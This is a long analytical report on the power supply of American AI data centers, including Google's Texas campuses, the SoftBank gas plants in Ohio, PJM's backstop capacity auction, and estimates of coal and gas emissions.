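Google has since begun construction on two buildings that will together cost about $1 billion, according to state filings summarized in *Google вложит $1 млрд в 2 дата-центра в Техасе* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Work started on 31 March 2026 and should finish by the end of March 2028. That is about as fast as the gas-powered campuses in West Texas, where Microsoft expects its first power in 2028.

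### How much the wind and sun would supply

Cleanview describes the data center as "powered almost entirely by co-located renewables". The planned wind and solar capacity of 1,545 MW is well above the data center's 850 MW, but wind and solar farms produce far less than their capacity on average. The table shows average output under three sets of assumed capacity factors. Those in the middle row are roughly typical of Texas, and the others represent worse and better sites.

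| Capacity factors (solar, wind) | Average solar output | Average wind output | Total | Share of 850 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22%, 33% | 132 MW | 312 MW | 444 MW | 52% |
| 25%, 38% | 150 MW | 359 MW | 509 MW | 60% |
| 28%, 43% | 168 MW | 406 MW | 574 MW | 68% |

If the data center draws its full 850 MW all year, it will use about 7.4 TWh, and the plants will generate about 4.5 TWh in the middle case. Cleanview's description would be more accurate if the data center drew much less. If it averaged 600 MW, for example, the plants would generate 85% of the electricity it used.

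The grid's share also depends on when the wind blows. In a simplified example, the panels produce 400 MW for nine hours a day and none the rest of the day. The wind farm produces 600 MW half the time and 120 MW the other half, and either level is equally likely at any time of day. These figures give nearly the same yearly averages as the middle row.

| Conditions | Share of hours | Wind and solar output | Needed from the grid |
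|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, strong wind | 19% | 1,000 MW | None (150 MW left over) |
| Sunny, weak wind | 19% | 520 MW | 330 MW |
| Dark, strong wind | 31% | 600 MW | 250 MW |
| Dark, weak wind | 31% | 120 MW | 730 MW |

On average the grid would supply 368 MW, or 43% of the data center's consumption, but the actual amount will vary with the weather. Wind in West Texas often picks up at night, which would help offset the loss of solar power. On some still nights, though, the campus will need nearly all of its 850 MW from other plants, many of which will burn gas.

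Batteries would do little to reduce the campus's total use of grid power. In the example, the campus has spare power in only 19% of hours, so storing all of it would cut the grid's average contribution from 368 MW to 340 MW at best. Batteries could still let the campus buy grid power when it is plentiful and use it when it is scarce. Covering one dark, nearly windless 15-hour night would take about 11 gigawatt-hours of storage. Google's agreement for the Steel River project in Arkansas, announced in July in *Our largest solar and battery storage project ever* (Conkling and Scott, 2026), includes about a quarter of that. *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project* (Johnson, 2026) gives its size as 2.5 GW of generation and 2.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries, due in 2029.

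Data centers also use batteries for shorter jobs, such as smoothing sudden swings in demand from AI training and reducing the need for diesel backup, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026).

### Why a shared connection is faster

By the end of 2025, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had pending requests to connect about 225 GW of data centers. Before connecting a large customer, ERCOT has to check whether the existing lines and substations can deliver the power, and the local utility may have to build more.

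AES had already spent years obtaining a grid connection for its wind and solar farms. The farms have 1,545 MW of capacity but an average output of 509 MW, so they use only a third of the connection on average. When the wind is strong, the data center uses the farms' power before it reaches the grid, and when the wind drops, the data center draws power from the grid through the same substation.

Cleanview interprets the documents to mean that Google is using AES's connection to avoid the queue, which would cut the wait from more than five years to 18 months. The main advantage of the Wilbarger design is therefore an early start, as it is for an off-grid gas plant.

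However, a developer starting a new wind farm would have to get it through the connection process before a data center could share its grid connection. The number of sites available this decade therefore depends on how many advanced projects developers already have.

Sharing a connection can reduce paperwork and equipment, but a connection built to send power out doesn't guarantee that the grid can send the same amount back. On a still evening, the lines around Wilbarger County will have to carry up to 850 MW to the campus, and other plants will have to generate it.

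Under Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, a large customer also needs state approval to share the grid connection of an existing stand-alone plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas then has 60 days to decide (Texas Register, 2026). The law exempts a plant that had registered with a large customer beside it by the time it first connected, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. AES has not finished its Wilbarger plants, so they may qualify for the exemption. Goodnight's wind farm was already running, so it had to go through the review.

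### Goodnight's wind farm

Goodnight is the first test of the new law. The 265.5 MW wind farm beside the campus has run since 2024. Crusoe asked to put two data center loads, of 265 MW and 260 MW, behind the wind farm's grid connection. The commission approved the first 5–0 in April (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). It approved the second in July, a little over six months after the application.

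At a capacity factor of 38%, the wind farm would produce about 101 MW on average, less than a fifth of the 525 MW that the two loads could draw. The grid would have to supply the rest, so this part of Goodnight would rely on it much more than Wilbarger would.

The approvals also require both data centers to shut down within 30 minutes if ERCOT declares an emergency. ERCOT pays nothing for this, and the data centers can't join its paid programs for cutting demand. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that the second approval was controversial because the developers argued that shutting down 525 MW of demand to free up a wind farm half that size counts the same wind farm twice.

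This objection has some merit. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW and both loads are running at full power, so the grid supplies the other 325 MW. If the first load shuts down, the grid has to supply only 60 MW, a reduction of 265 MW, which is about as much as the wind farm could ever produce. The commission answered that the second load would then use up the wind power, leaving none for the grid. ERCOT had the broader worry that if the rule covered only demand equal to the plant's capacity, a developer could pair a huge data center with a small wind farm and keep most of the data center running through an emergency.

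Crusoe said a 30-minute shutdown could damage hardware and lose computing work. The commission treated this as a risk that developers accept in return for connecting early. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Construction Dive, Chris Talley of GridTracker wrote that the arrangement "now essentially requires full backup capacity". Talley later explained that he meant enough capacity to run the data center without the grid for a meaningful time, and called it an untested assumption. Goodnight has planned for something similar, with 519 MW of diesel generators on site.

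The rule could affect which fuels developers choose. A company that has to pay for full backup anyway may decide to run its own gas plant all year. White & Case suggests that the rule could encourage both long-lasting batteries and fully off-grid sites.

### Goodnight's gas plant

Crusoe's application covers 20 aeroderivative turbines. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that the plant would supply Buildings 5 and 6, which would have no grid connection, and back up Building 4. The first four buildings would use the grid.

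The plant could emit 4,594,980 short tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to TCEQ's *Resumen en Lenguaje Sencillo del Permiso Inicial de Revisión de Nuevas Fuentes*, a Spanish-language summary of the application. Running at full power all year, its 933 MW of turbines would generate about 8.2 TWh and emit 0.56 tons per megawatt-hour. That is about 15% above the rate for the West Texas plants, as expected from smaller turbines.

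Actual emissions will depend on how much power the buildings use. Cleanview puts the whole campus at about 1,030 MW, which leaves roughly 505 MW for Buildings 5 and 6 if the grid supplies 525 MW. At that level, the plant would emit about 2.5 million tons a year. But according to the application, Crusoe intends to run the turbines at full load at all times, which would make sense only if the buildings need much more than 505 MW.

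All of these turbines would have catalysts, unlike many of xAI's in Southaven. The application lists emissions of 552 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, less than a quarter of what 33 of xAI's turbines could emit.

It is still unclear whether Crusoe will build the plant. White & Case describe the turbines as under construction, but Trinetti (2026), in *Google's Goodnight Data Centers*, still called the plant "proposed" on 28 September, with questions about its permit and water supply unresolved. Trinetti's account seems more reliable because it is later and more detailed, and because Cleanview's satellite images from February showed no turbines on the site. Trinetti also reports that the plant has firm pipeline capacity from December 2026, so the developers were still preparing for it.

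The buildings are further along. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2026) lists a completion date of 28 May 2027 for Building 5, and Building 6 is due two months later. A Minnesota county official who toured the site in October said the data center should be complete by the end of 2027, according to MIX 94.9's *Stearns County Commissioner Tours Google Data Center Taking Shape Near Amarillo*. If the gas plant is late, Google will have two finished buildings without their planned power supply.

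Google told Axios that it had no contract for the gas plant and wouldn't comment on whether it might sign one (*Google eyes natural gas as AI power demand outpaces clean energy*, April 2026). It did confirm an agreement for the wind power. Latitude Media notes that Crusoe had moved the wind-powered part of the campus into a separate company, Ensign Infrastructure, a move that could keep Google's contract legally separate from the gas turbines.

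Trinetti reports that Google now controls the core data center site through a lease financing led by Bank of America. If Buildings 5 and 6 run on gas, Google's computers will use that power, whichever company signed the contract.

Goodnight is one of several Google projects that involve gas. Cleanview finds no visible role for gas in Google's data center plans before 2025. In October 2025, Google agreed to buy most of the output of a 400 MW gas plant in Illinois that is meant to capture about 90% of its carbon dioxide. In June 2026, it launched the Meitner campus in the Texas Panhandle and highlighted the "dedicated clean power" there. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* (Patel, 2026) describes the campus as combining wind, solar, storage and gas. The utility Black Hills plans to spend $1.8 billion on gas plants for another Google data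 center, according to *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre* (Pattanaik, 2026).

### The biggest buyers of clean power

The Clean Energy Buyers Association (CEBA), a trade group for companies that buy carbon-free power, argues that the signatories were adding new supply to the grid long before the pledge. CEBA's *A Pledge for Power*, published the day after the signing, says corporate buyers have contracted for more than 127 GW of clean energy since 2014, of which at least 65.6 GW is operating. It credits Amazon with more than 40 GW, Meta with nearly 28 GW and Google with more than 22 GW. The figures for Meta and Google include projects outside the United States. CEBA gives no total for Microsoft. Oracle, another signatory, has invested in 1.7 GW of wind power in Texas, according to Windtech International's *Oracle invests in 1.7 GW of wind generation in Texas*.

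CEBA's basic point is sound, although it has an interest in making the signatories look good because several are members and some sit on its board. CEBA says that Google's 22 GW could power 4.7 million homes and Amazon's 40 GW could power 12 million. At 1.2 kilowatts per home, that implies average capacity factors of about 26% and 36%. At those capacity factors, the 65.6 GW now operating would generate between 149 and 207 TWh a year, about as much as all American data centers used in 2024.

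Demand is growing faster than this supply, though. If every contract in the 127 GW total led to a working plant, they would generate between 289 and 400 TWh, which barely reaches the bottom of EPRI's range for data centers in 2030. Actual generation would be lower because the total includes batteries, which don't generate electricity. Some of the nuclear deals in CEBA's list also involve reactors that were already running.

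### Matching by the year or by the hour

Companies usually compare a year's clean energy purchases with a year's consumption. Google could use this method to make Wilbarger fully "clean" on paper. In the example above, the campus falls short by an average of 340 MW, which Google could cover over a year by buying the output of another 1,360 MW of solar panels elsewhere in Texas.

However, the new panels would produce nothing at night, so the campus would still need grid power then. This grid power would average 306 MW over the year, or 36% of the campus's consumption. Google could correctly report that its purchases matched 100% of its annual consumption, even though they matched only 64% hour by hour. To close that gap, it would need batteries, more wind or a source that runs at night, such as nuclear or geothermal power.

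Yearly matching could cover even the gas-powered buildings at Goodnight. Google says it has contracted for more than 7,800 MW of new generation and capacity in Texas. At a capacity factor of 30%, that would supply about 2,300 MW on average, more than Wilbarger and all of Goodnight would draw together. However, Google needs some of this power for its other Texas data centers, and buildings with no grid connection couldn't physically receive any of it. An hourly comparison on the same grid would show that two buildings run entirely on gas, which a yearly total would hide.

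Google has set a stricter goal of running on carbon-free energy every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. Buildings 5 and 6 would make that goal harder to reach.

### Federal obstacles

CEBA names outdated permitting rules as the greatest barrier to new clean power and asks politicians to stop turning permits into a political fight. The advocacy group Climate Power blames the administration more directly. Its *Trump's Bans on Clean Energy Will Doom Data Centers* says Trump has canceled 354 clean energy projects since taking office. Developers also drop projects for reasons such as high interest rates or expensive grid upgrades, so the administration probably didn't cause all of these cancellations.

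Federal permits matter most for wind farms at sea and on federal land. Most land in Texas is private, so the state is one of the easier places to build a wind farm under an administration hostile to wind power, although the Federal Aviation Administration still reviews tall turbines.

The budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 ended the main federal tax credits for wind and solar early, which affects projects in every state. To qualify, a project must have started construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. If AES missed the construction deadline at Wilbarger, its wind farm would have about four months to spare before the service deadline. Steel River, which is due in 2029, can qualify only if construction began by 4 July 2026.

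The credit for wind has recently been worth about $30 per megawatt-hour for ten years. The Wilbarger wind farm would generate about 3.1 TWh a year, so losing the credit would cost about $94 million a year, or $13 for each megawatt-hour the data center uses. That is a lot for a wind developer to absorb, but Google could cover it with little more than 1% of the revenue from an 850 MW campus, which would earn $8.5 billion a year at the $10 million per megawatt that AI data centers can bring in. A delay of several months would cost Google far more. The federal actions that slow projects are therefore probably a bigger deterrent to hyperscalers than the end of the credits.

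### How the pledge would count each supply

The Wilbarger plants are new, and Google is paying for their output, so they pass the pledge's additive test. The other 40% of the campus's energy is open to question, since the pledge doesn't specify a method of matching. Google could meet a yearly standard with more solar contracts, but an hourly standard would be much more expensive.

The Goodnight gas plant would pass more easily, despite its emissions, as long as Google paid for the power. It would be a new plant, built only because of the data center, and it could supply all the power Buildings 5 and 6 need at any hour.

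The existing Goodnight wind farm is the hardest supply to count as new, because it was generating carbon-free power for the grid before the data center arrived and would presumably have continued to do so. Under the pledge's wording, Google would need other new supply to cover the grid-connected buildings, and another gas plant would qualify.

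## Ohio and the PJM region: new plants that supply data centers through the grid

A data center that stays on the public grid can still satisfy the pledge if its owner brings or buys enough new supply. The largest plan of this kind is in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, wants to build about 10 GW of power plants for a 10 GW data center campus. Almost all of the plants would burn gas, and they would connect to the PJM grid. PJM is separately preparing to buy new capacity of any fuel type for its whole region, and the White House wants data centers to pay for it.

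### The Portsmouth project

The campus would stand on and around the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the federal government enriched uranium until 2001. The Department of Energy is leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy. The department announced the project on 20 March 2026, sixteen days after the first companies signed the pledge. Officials broke ground the same day, according to the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026).

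The Department of Energy presents the project as complying with the pledge. But *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) notes that the government had already announced part of the deal, including the Japanese money for the gas plants, under a trade agreement with Japan.

The table combines the funding in a fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026) with later reports on permits and planning.

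| Part of the project | Who pays | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants, at least 9.2 GW | $33.3 billion of Japanese funding | Ohio regulators still reviewing the first 1.7 GW |
| New 765-kilovolt lines and four substations | SB Energy, $4.2 billion | PJM preparing to study them |
| Data center campus | SoftBank, with OpenAI as a planned user for twenty years | State permits pending |
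| Faster cleanup of the old uranium plant | SB Energy | Demolition under way |

Ohio senator Bernie Moreno said in March that the project was "fully funded" (WYSU, 2026), but the permits are much further behind. State regulators were still reviewing the first gas plant on 19 November, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). The developers also need water permits for work affecting 14 streams and 18 wetlands, and the state scheduled a public meeting on them for 4 November (Salley, 2026, *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits*). Applications the developers filed in October describe six data center buildings and an expansion onto private land around the federal site (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*).

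The funding equals about $3,600 per kilowatt of gas capacity, nearly twice what Constellation is spending per kilowatt to restart Three Mile Island. Part of the money may be for other works, such as a gas pipeline. Analysts interviewed in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) saw more pitfalls than potential benefits in the plan.

### Lines, pipelines and dates

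Generating a constant 10 GW for the campus would burn about 1.9 billion cubic feet of gas a day at the West Texas plants' rate of fuel use, so the plan includes a new interstate pipeline. The 765-kilovolt lines would carry power at the highest voltage on the American grid. AEP Ohio had only begun planning their routes in March, according to Rigzone's *AEP, SoftBank Ink Deal with US DOE*.

Ohio has since asked PJM to speed up the grid work by using the State Agreement Approach, under which PJM plans power lines at a state's request. PJM devised the approach for New Jersey's offshore wind farms. PJM filed the signed study agreement with federal regulators on 13 October. Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026) reports that the agreement lets the gas plants skip the ordinary interconnection queue and lists 77 turbines, all from GE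 Vernova.

The timetable is still approximate. The Department of Energy expected construction to start in 2026 and employ more than 10,000 people over four years, which suggests completion around 2030 at the earliest. Particle News' *SoftBank’s SB Energy to Build 10GW AI Campus at Ohio DOE Site*, an automated news summary, gives 2029 as the target for grid power at the site. SB Energy will build the campus in stages, so some buildings could open long before the last turbines arrive.

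By October, the planned gas capacity had grown to about 10.2 GW (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). That is only 2% more than the data center's expected demand. Microsoft's off-grid campus in Texas will have about 30% more turbine capacity than it needs, and Amazon's about 50%. SB Energy can plan for fewer spare turbines because it can draw backup power from the grid.

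This saves money and equipment but weakens one of the project's selling points, SB Energy's promise to make excess power available to the public. Once the campus draws its full 10 GW, there will be little excess, and if a tenth of the turbines were out of service, the grid would have to supply about 0.8 GW. The public is more likely to benefit in the early years, if SB Energy finishes power plants before it fills the data center buildings.

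Ohio's permitting system also affects the choice of fuel. On 19 November, the Ohio Power Siting Board approved two gas plants that will serve data centers without a grid connection, Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026) reports. The board approved one despite a backlash from local voters, while renewable projects have been denied or blocked over local objections, according to Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash*. A company could therefore find it harder to get approval for new solar power for an Ohio data center than for gas.

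### The January intervention in PJM

In January 2026, about seven weeks before the companies signed the pledge, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to hold an emergency power auction. Technology companies would bid for 15-year contracts with new power plants, compared with the one-year commitments in PJM's regular auctions.

The companies had little reason to object. *Trump says he'll make tech firms pay for power. They'd love to* (Ma and Tang, 2026) reports that the companies were already seeking power from every source they could find and had plenty of money to pay for it. A long contract would also give them a more predictable price.

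In July, PJM's regular capacity auction for the year starting in June 2028 left it 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, even at the highest allowed price. The auction secured 138 GW for $16.4 billion, according to EUCI, an energy training company. That works out to the auction's price cap of $325 per megawatt-day, the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day.

In response, PJM is helping data centers and power plant developers find each other and sign private contracts, and it plans to buy whatever capacity is still missing in a one-time "Reliability Backstop Procurement". The White House originally wanted technology companies to bid. Under PJM's plan, power plant developers would make the offers instead, and PJM would pass the cost to the companies that sell electricity to end users.

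### How the purchase would work

PJM set out the design in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) and the detailed rules in PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026). The steps are:

1. PJM starts with the shortfall from the July auction. It measures this in accredited capacity, the part of each plant's capacity that it credits.
2. It subtracts new supply that others have already arranged. A private contract counts if it lasts at least five years, the plant will open by June 2032, and the data center it serves will arrive by the 2028–29 delivery year.
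3. Developers offer new plants at a fixed price for each year until mid-2043 and post collateral.
4. PJM rejects offers without a believable plan for land, permits, equipment and financing.
5. It ranks the remaining offers by starting year, and then by cost among plants that start in the same year. The average price of the chosen offers cannot exceed $555 per megawatt-day.
6. Each chosen plant must still sell its capacity in PJM's regular auctions. If the auction price is below its contract price, customers pay the difference, and if it is above, the plant pays the difference back.

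For example, a plant with a contract price of $500 per megawatt would receive $325 from a regular auction at the current cap and another $175 from the backstop. If the auction price rose to $600, the plant would return $100 and still keep $500.

If PJM bought the whole 6,831 MW at an average of $555 and the auction price stayed at $325, the extra cost would be about $570 million a year. Data centers are less certain to pay all of it than the White House's description suggests. PJM bills electricity suppliers, and state rules determine how those suppliers charge their customers. PJM's July design would spread the costs over everyone in the area, including households, if a local utility didn't assign them to particular customers.

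PJM thought the success of its backstop auction plan depended on states protecting retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Several states are writing separate rates for large customers, which could provide this protection.

### What FERC and the Energy Department have done

PJM moved the purchase from 2027 to September 2026 because of growing demand from data centers (Acharya (2026), in *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*). But on 29 September, the day before developers could start making offers, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted most of the plan and suspended it for five months. The main dispute was over who would pay. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

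PJM had planned to divide the bill among local areas by their forecast growth in demand and to fix each area's share for fifteen years. Developers often propose more data centers than they build. An area with an inflated forecast could therefore have paid for years on behalf of data centers that never opened.

The Energy Department took up this problem in an October filing supporting FERC's recommendations. According to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, the department wanted PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is dropped, so that the customers responsible pay the costs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) links the filing to the pledge and says large customers should be able to "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need. Its list of aims includes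 accurate demand figures and protection for households but doesn't mention a fuel.

On 29 October, PJM filed an amended plan that would now allocate costs according to the growth in large customers' demand, measured from the actual summer peak of 2026. Local utilities would have to report which new demand is firm. Developers would make their offers from 1 to 28 March 2027, and PJM would announce the results on 10 May, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). The fuel mix of the winning projects will not be known until then.

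The purchase may also be small. Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, roughly the capacity of one large gas plant. In March, the White House had said it expected the January intervention to drive "the single largest development of power plants in U.S. history". The backstop alone now looks unlikely to do that, though private contracts could still bring in much more capacity, and PJM expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038.

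FERC also rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large new customers that did not bring enough generation to match their demand. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The rejection removes, at least for now, one of the stronger reasons for a company in the region to bring its own plant.

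### Which plants the purchase would favor

The rules treat all fuels alike, but they would help some much more than others because they give the most weight to how soon a project could start. A battery that could start in 2028 at $540 per megawatt-day would rank ahead of a gas plant that could start in 2030 at $350, as long as the average stayed within the limit. Developers can usually build batteries faster than gas plants, so the ranking favors batteries. A small target would make speed even more important, because a few early projects could fill it before PJM reached the later ones.

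The contracts also end in mid-2043 regardless of when a plant opens, which hurts reactors most because they are slow to build. A battery starting in 2028 would get fifteen years of payments, while a plant starting in June 2032 would get eleven.

The price limit also matters. The table compares three hypothetical 1 GW plants that each receive $555 per megawatt-day for their accredited capacity and whose investors want a return of 8% a year. The construction costs and accreditation rates are rough assumptions.

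| Plant | Construction cost | Return needed per year | Accredited share | Capacity payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour battery | $1.2 billion | $96 million | 50% | $101 million |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | $2.5 billion | $200 million | 75% | $152 million |
| New reactor | $10 billion | $800 million | 95% | $192 million |

The payment covers the battery's return and three-quarters of the gas plant's, but only a quarter of the reactor's. All three could earn more by selling energy, and the reactor would sell the most. At $40 per megawatt-hour, its 7.9 TWh a year would bring in $316 million before fuel and wages, which is still far too little. The battery looks better in this comparison than it is because it wears out sooner, so its owner has to recover the cost faster.

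Nuclear restarts and uprates do much better. On the same assumptions, a restart costing $1.6 billion for 835 MW, like the one at Three Mile Island, would need $128 million a year and receive $161 million. PJM's rules allow both kinds of project if they haven't already sold their capacity for a future year. New reactor designs face another obstacle because the draft rules require a developer or its contractor to have finished at least one plant of comparable technology and size in the past ten years. Nobody has done this with the designs that Meta and Amazon have chosen.

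Gas developers, by contrast, must show that a pipeline company intends to provide enough capacity, and a letter of intent from a turbine manufacturer doesn't count as evidence of an order. Because the wait for turbines can be as long as seven or eight years, a developer that ordered after the March deadline could easily miss June 2032. This favors companies that already have turbines, such as AEP, which had secured 13 GW by August (Howland (2026), in *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines*).

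PJM's rules also put the risk of delay on the developer. A late plant pays a charge equal to 20% of its contract price, but can avoid it if grid upgrades alone caused the delay. A 500 MW gas plant with a price of $400 per MW-day and an accredited share of 75% would pay about $11 million a year. PJM cancels the contract after three years of delay, so the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, which opened seven years late, would have lost such a contract.

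Although speed favors batteries, accreditation counts against them. A four-hour battery is useful in a short evening peak but may run out during a long winter shortage. As developers add more batteries, the remaining shortages are likely to be longer, so PJM could reduce the credit it gives each battery. Under the contracts, the seller bears that risk.

For the 2028–29 year, PJM requires about 0.94 GW of accredited capacity for each gigawatt of peak demand, so the 10 GW Portsmouth campus would need about 9.4 GW. The planned 10.2 GW of gas plants would provide that only if PJM credited them with about 92% of their capacity. PJM has credited gas plants with less than that in recent auctions. If it credited these with 75%, SB Energy would be about 1.8 GW short. The company could close the gap with batteries, more turbines or a firm commitment to cut the campus's demand when supply is tight.

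### Old coal plants

Most of the capacity PJM buys will not be running before 2028, so existing plants, including some that burn coal, have to meet demand until then. PJM's purchase would not pay an old coal plant just to stay open, because the capacity has to be new, but a developer could build a gas plant or battery that takes over a closing plant's right to use the grid.

Coal generation in the United States rose by 13% in 2025, after years of mostly falling. Bittle reports in *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal* that the federal Energy Information Administration attributed the rise partly to data centers. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, utilities almost doubled their coal generation. Coal generation also rose in nearby Pennsylvania and West Virginia.

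Gas exports also contributed by pushing up the price of gas, which made coal cheaper by comparison. Energy Connects' *Data Centers and Coal Helped Drive Up US Emissions in 2025* (2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group linked the increase in coal generation to higher gas prices. Rhodium also said that data centers and cryptocurrency mining had raised electricity use, and that a cold winter had raised demand for heating. Neither the federal agency nor Rhodium quantified each cause's share of the coal increase.

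American coal plants generated about 650 TWh in 2024, so a 13% rise is about 85 TWh. If data center demand grew at a steady rate from its 2024 level to somewhere in EPRI's range for 2030, it rose by about 24 to 51 TWh in 2025. Even if coal plants had supplied all of that growth, data centers would account for roughly 28 to 60% of the increase in coal generation. The true share is probably lower, because gas, wind and solar plants met some of the new demand.

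It may not be possible to divide the increase in coal generation neatly between data center demand and high gas prices, because some of it required both. Expensive gas would have led utilities to burn more coal even without new data centers, but utilities could have met more of the data centers' demand with gas plants if gas had been cheap.

Federal orders explain much less of the rise. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used emergency powers to stop the retirement of at least half a dozen coal plants, but Bittle reports that these plants have been running less than they did before Trump took office. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, the first major coal plant to receive such an order, generated less in each of three consecutive quarters than it had a year earlier. The orders kept capacity available to grid operators, but the additional coal power came mainly from other plants.

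The White House says it saved 74 coal plants through relief from environmental rules, a separate policy from the emergency orders. It also says an executive order on the grid kept 17 GW of power plants from closing. Wright can also use the emergency law for short crises. On 1 September 2026, his department authorized PJM to run specified plants and, as a last resort, to direct backup generators to operate (Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026)).

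Data centers have probably had a larger effect on how long owners expect to keep their coal plants. Steve Piper of S&P Global told Bittle that he still expects coal to decline, but more slowly because of the AI boom. An owner that expects high power prices for several more years has a good reason to repair an old plant instead of closing it. The 2025 increase came before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused it. The pledge could help reduce coal use later if companies add enough new supply to the grid, but each year of delay at Portsmouth or in PJM's purchase gives coal plant owners another reason to postpone closing their plants.

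## How much gas is planned and what it would emit

The gas plants in West Texas, Southaven and Ohio are part of a much larger group. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 plants, totaling over 115 GW, to supply American data centers directly, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Less than a fifth of that capacity is running or under construction. Estimates of the planned plants' emissions range from about 200 million to 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, mainly because analysts assume different numbers of running hours.

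### Four national counts

Cleanview's first count, *Bypassing the Grid* (February 2026), identified 46 data centers with plans to generate their own power. Developers had announced 90% of them in 2025. The count's total of 56 GW is the capacity of the data centers, while Cleanview's later totals measure the capacity of their power plants, which usually include spare turbines. The rise from 56 GW in February to about 90 GW in June therefore overstates the growth.

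BloombergNEF, an energy research firm owned by Bloomberg, counts gas plants on data center sites. Its March total was worldwide, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) uses a US total from August. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports the November update, which gives both world and US totals.

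The Environmental Integrity Project (EIP), which campaigns for stricter enforcement of pollution laws, compiled a list of plants from permits, company statements and news reports up to 30 April. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026) left out plants that might serve a data center only through the grid. It also drew on data from Cleanview and Global Energy Monitor, so its total is not independent of the others.

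Global Energy Monitor (GEM), a nonprofit that tracks energy projects worldwide, has the highest count. Its count includes plants of 50 MW or more that developers are building mainly for data centers, whether behind the meter or otherwise dedicated to them (Martos, 2026).

The table covers American plants except where it says otherwise.

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | What the count covers | Projects | Capacity |
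|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Cleanview | Data centers planning their own power | 46 | 56 GW of data centers |
| March | BloombergNEF | On-site gas plants worldwide | 115 | 114 GW |
| June | Cleanview | Behind-the-meter generation | Not given | About 90 GW |
| July | EIP | Gas plants dedicated to data centers | 74 | 143 GW |
| August | Cleanview | Behind-the-meter generation | About 60 data centers | 97 GW |
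| August | BloombergNEF | On-site gas plants | 99 | 126 GW |
| August | GEM | Gas plants built mainly for data centers | Not given | 189 GW |
| October | Cleanview | Behind-the-meter gas plants | More than 100 | Over 115 GW |
| November | BloombergNEF | On-site gas plants | Not given | 165 GW |

Cleanview's August figure of 97 GW comes from an AFP report published by eNCA, *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*. It is separate from GEM's total for the end of 2025, which Down To Earth (2026) also gives as 97 GW. GEM's total nearly doubled in the following six months.

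The largest of the three August counts is almost twice the smallest, partly because the trackers use different criteria for what to include. EIP's list, for example, includes the 9.2 GW of gas plants at Portsmouth, although those plants will connect to the PJM grid. It also appears to count Chevron's West Texas project twice, once as the Kilby plant and once as a 5 GW "Chevron AI Data Center Project" with no county listed. Without Portsmouth and the second Chevron entry, EIP's total would fall by a tenth, to about 129 GW.

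The trackers agree much more closely on where the plants would be. Texas has about 41% of the capacity in both GEM's count and Cleanview's August count, and 32 of the 74 plants in EIP's count.

None of these totals is limited to companies that signed the pledge. Anthropic was not among the March signatories, but *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that between June and October it went from an insignificant buyer of behind-the-meter gas power to one of the largest. AFP found that AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI had signed leases for more than 10 GW of behind-the-meter power.

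### What is running and what is only proposed

| Count | Operating | Under construction | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March (worldwide) | 2 GW | About 7.5 GW | About 106 GW |
| GEM, August | Not included | 16.9 GW | About 172 GW |
| Cleanview, October | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW | About 94 GW |

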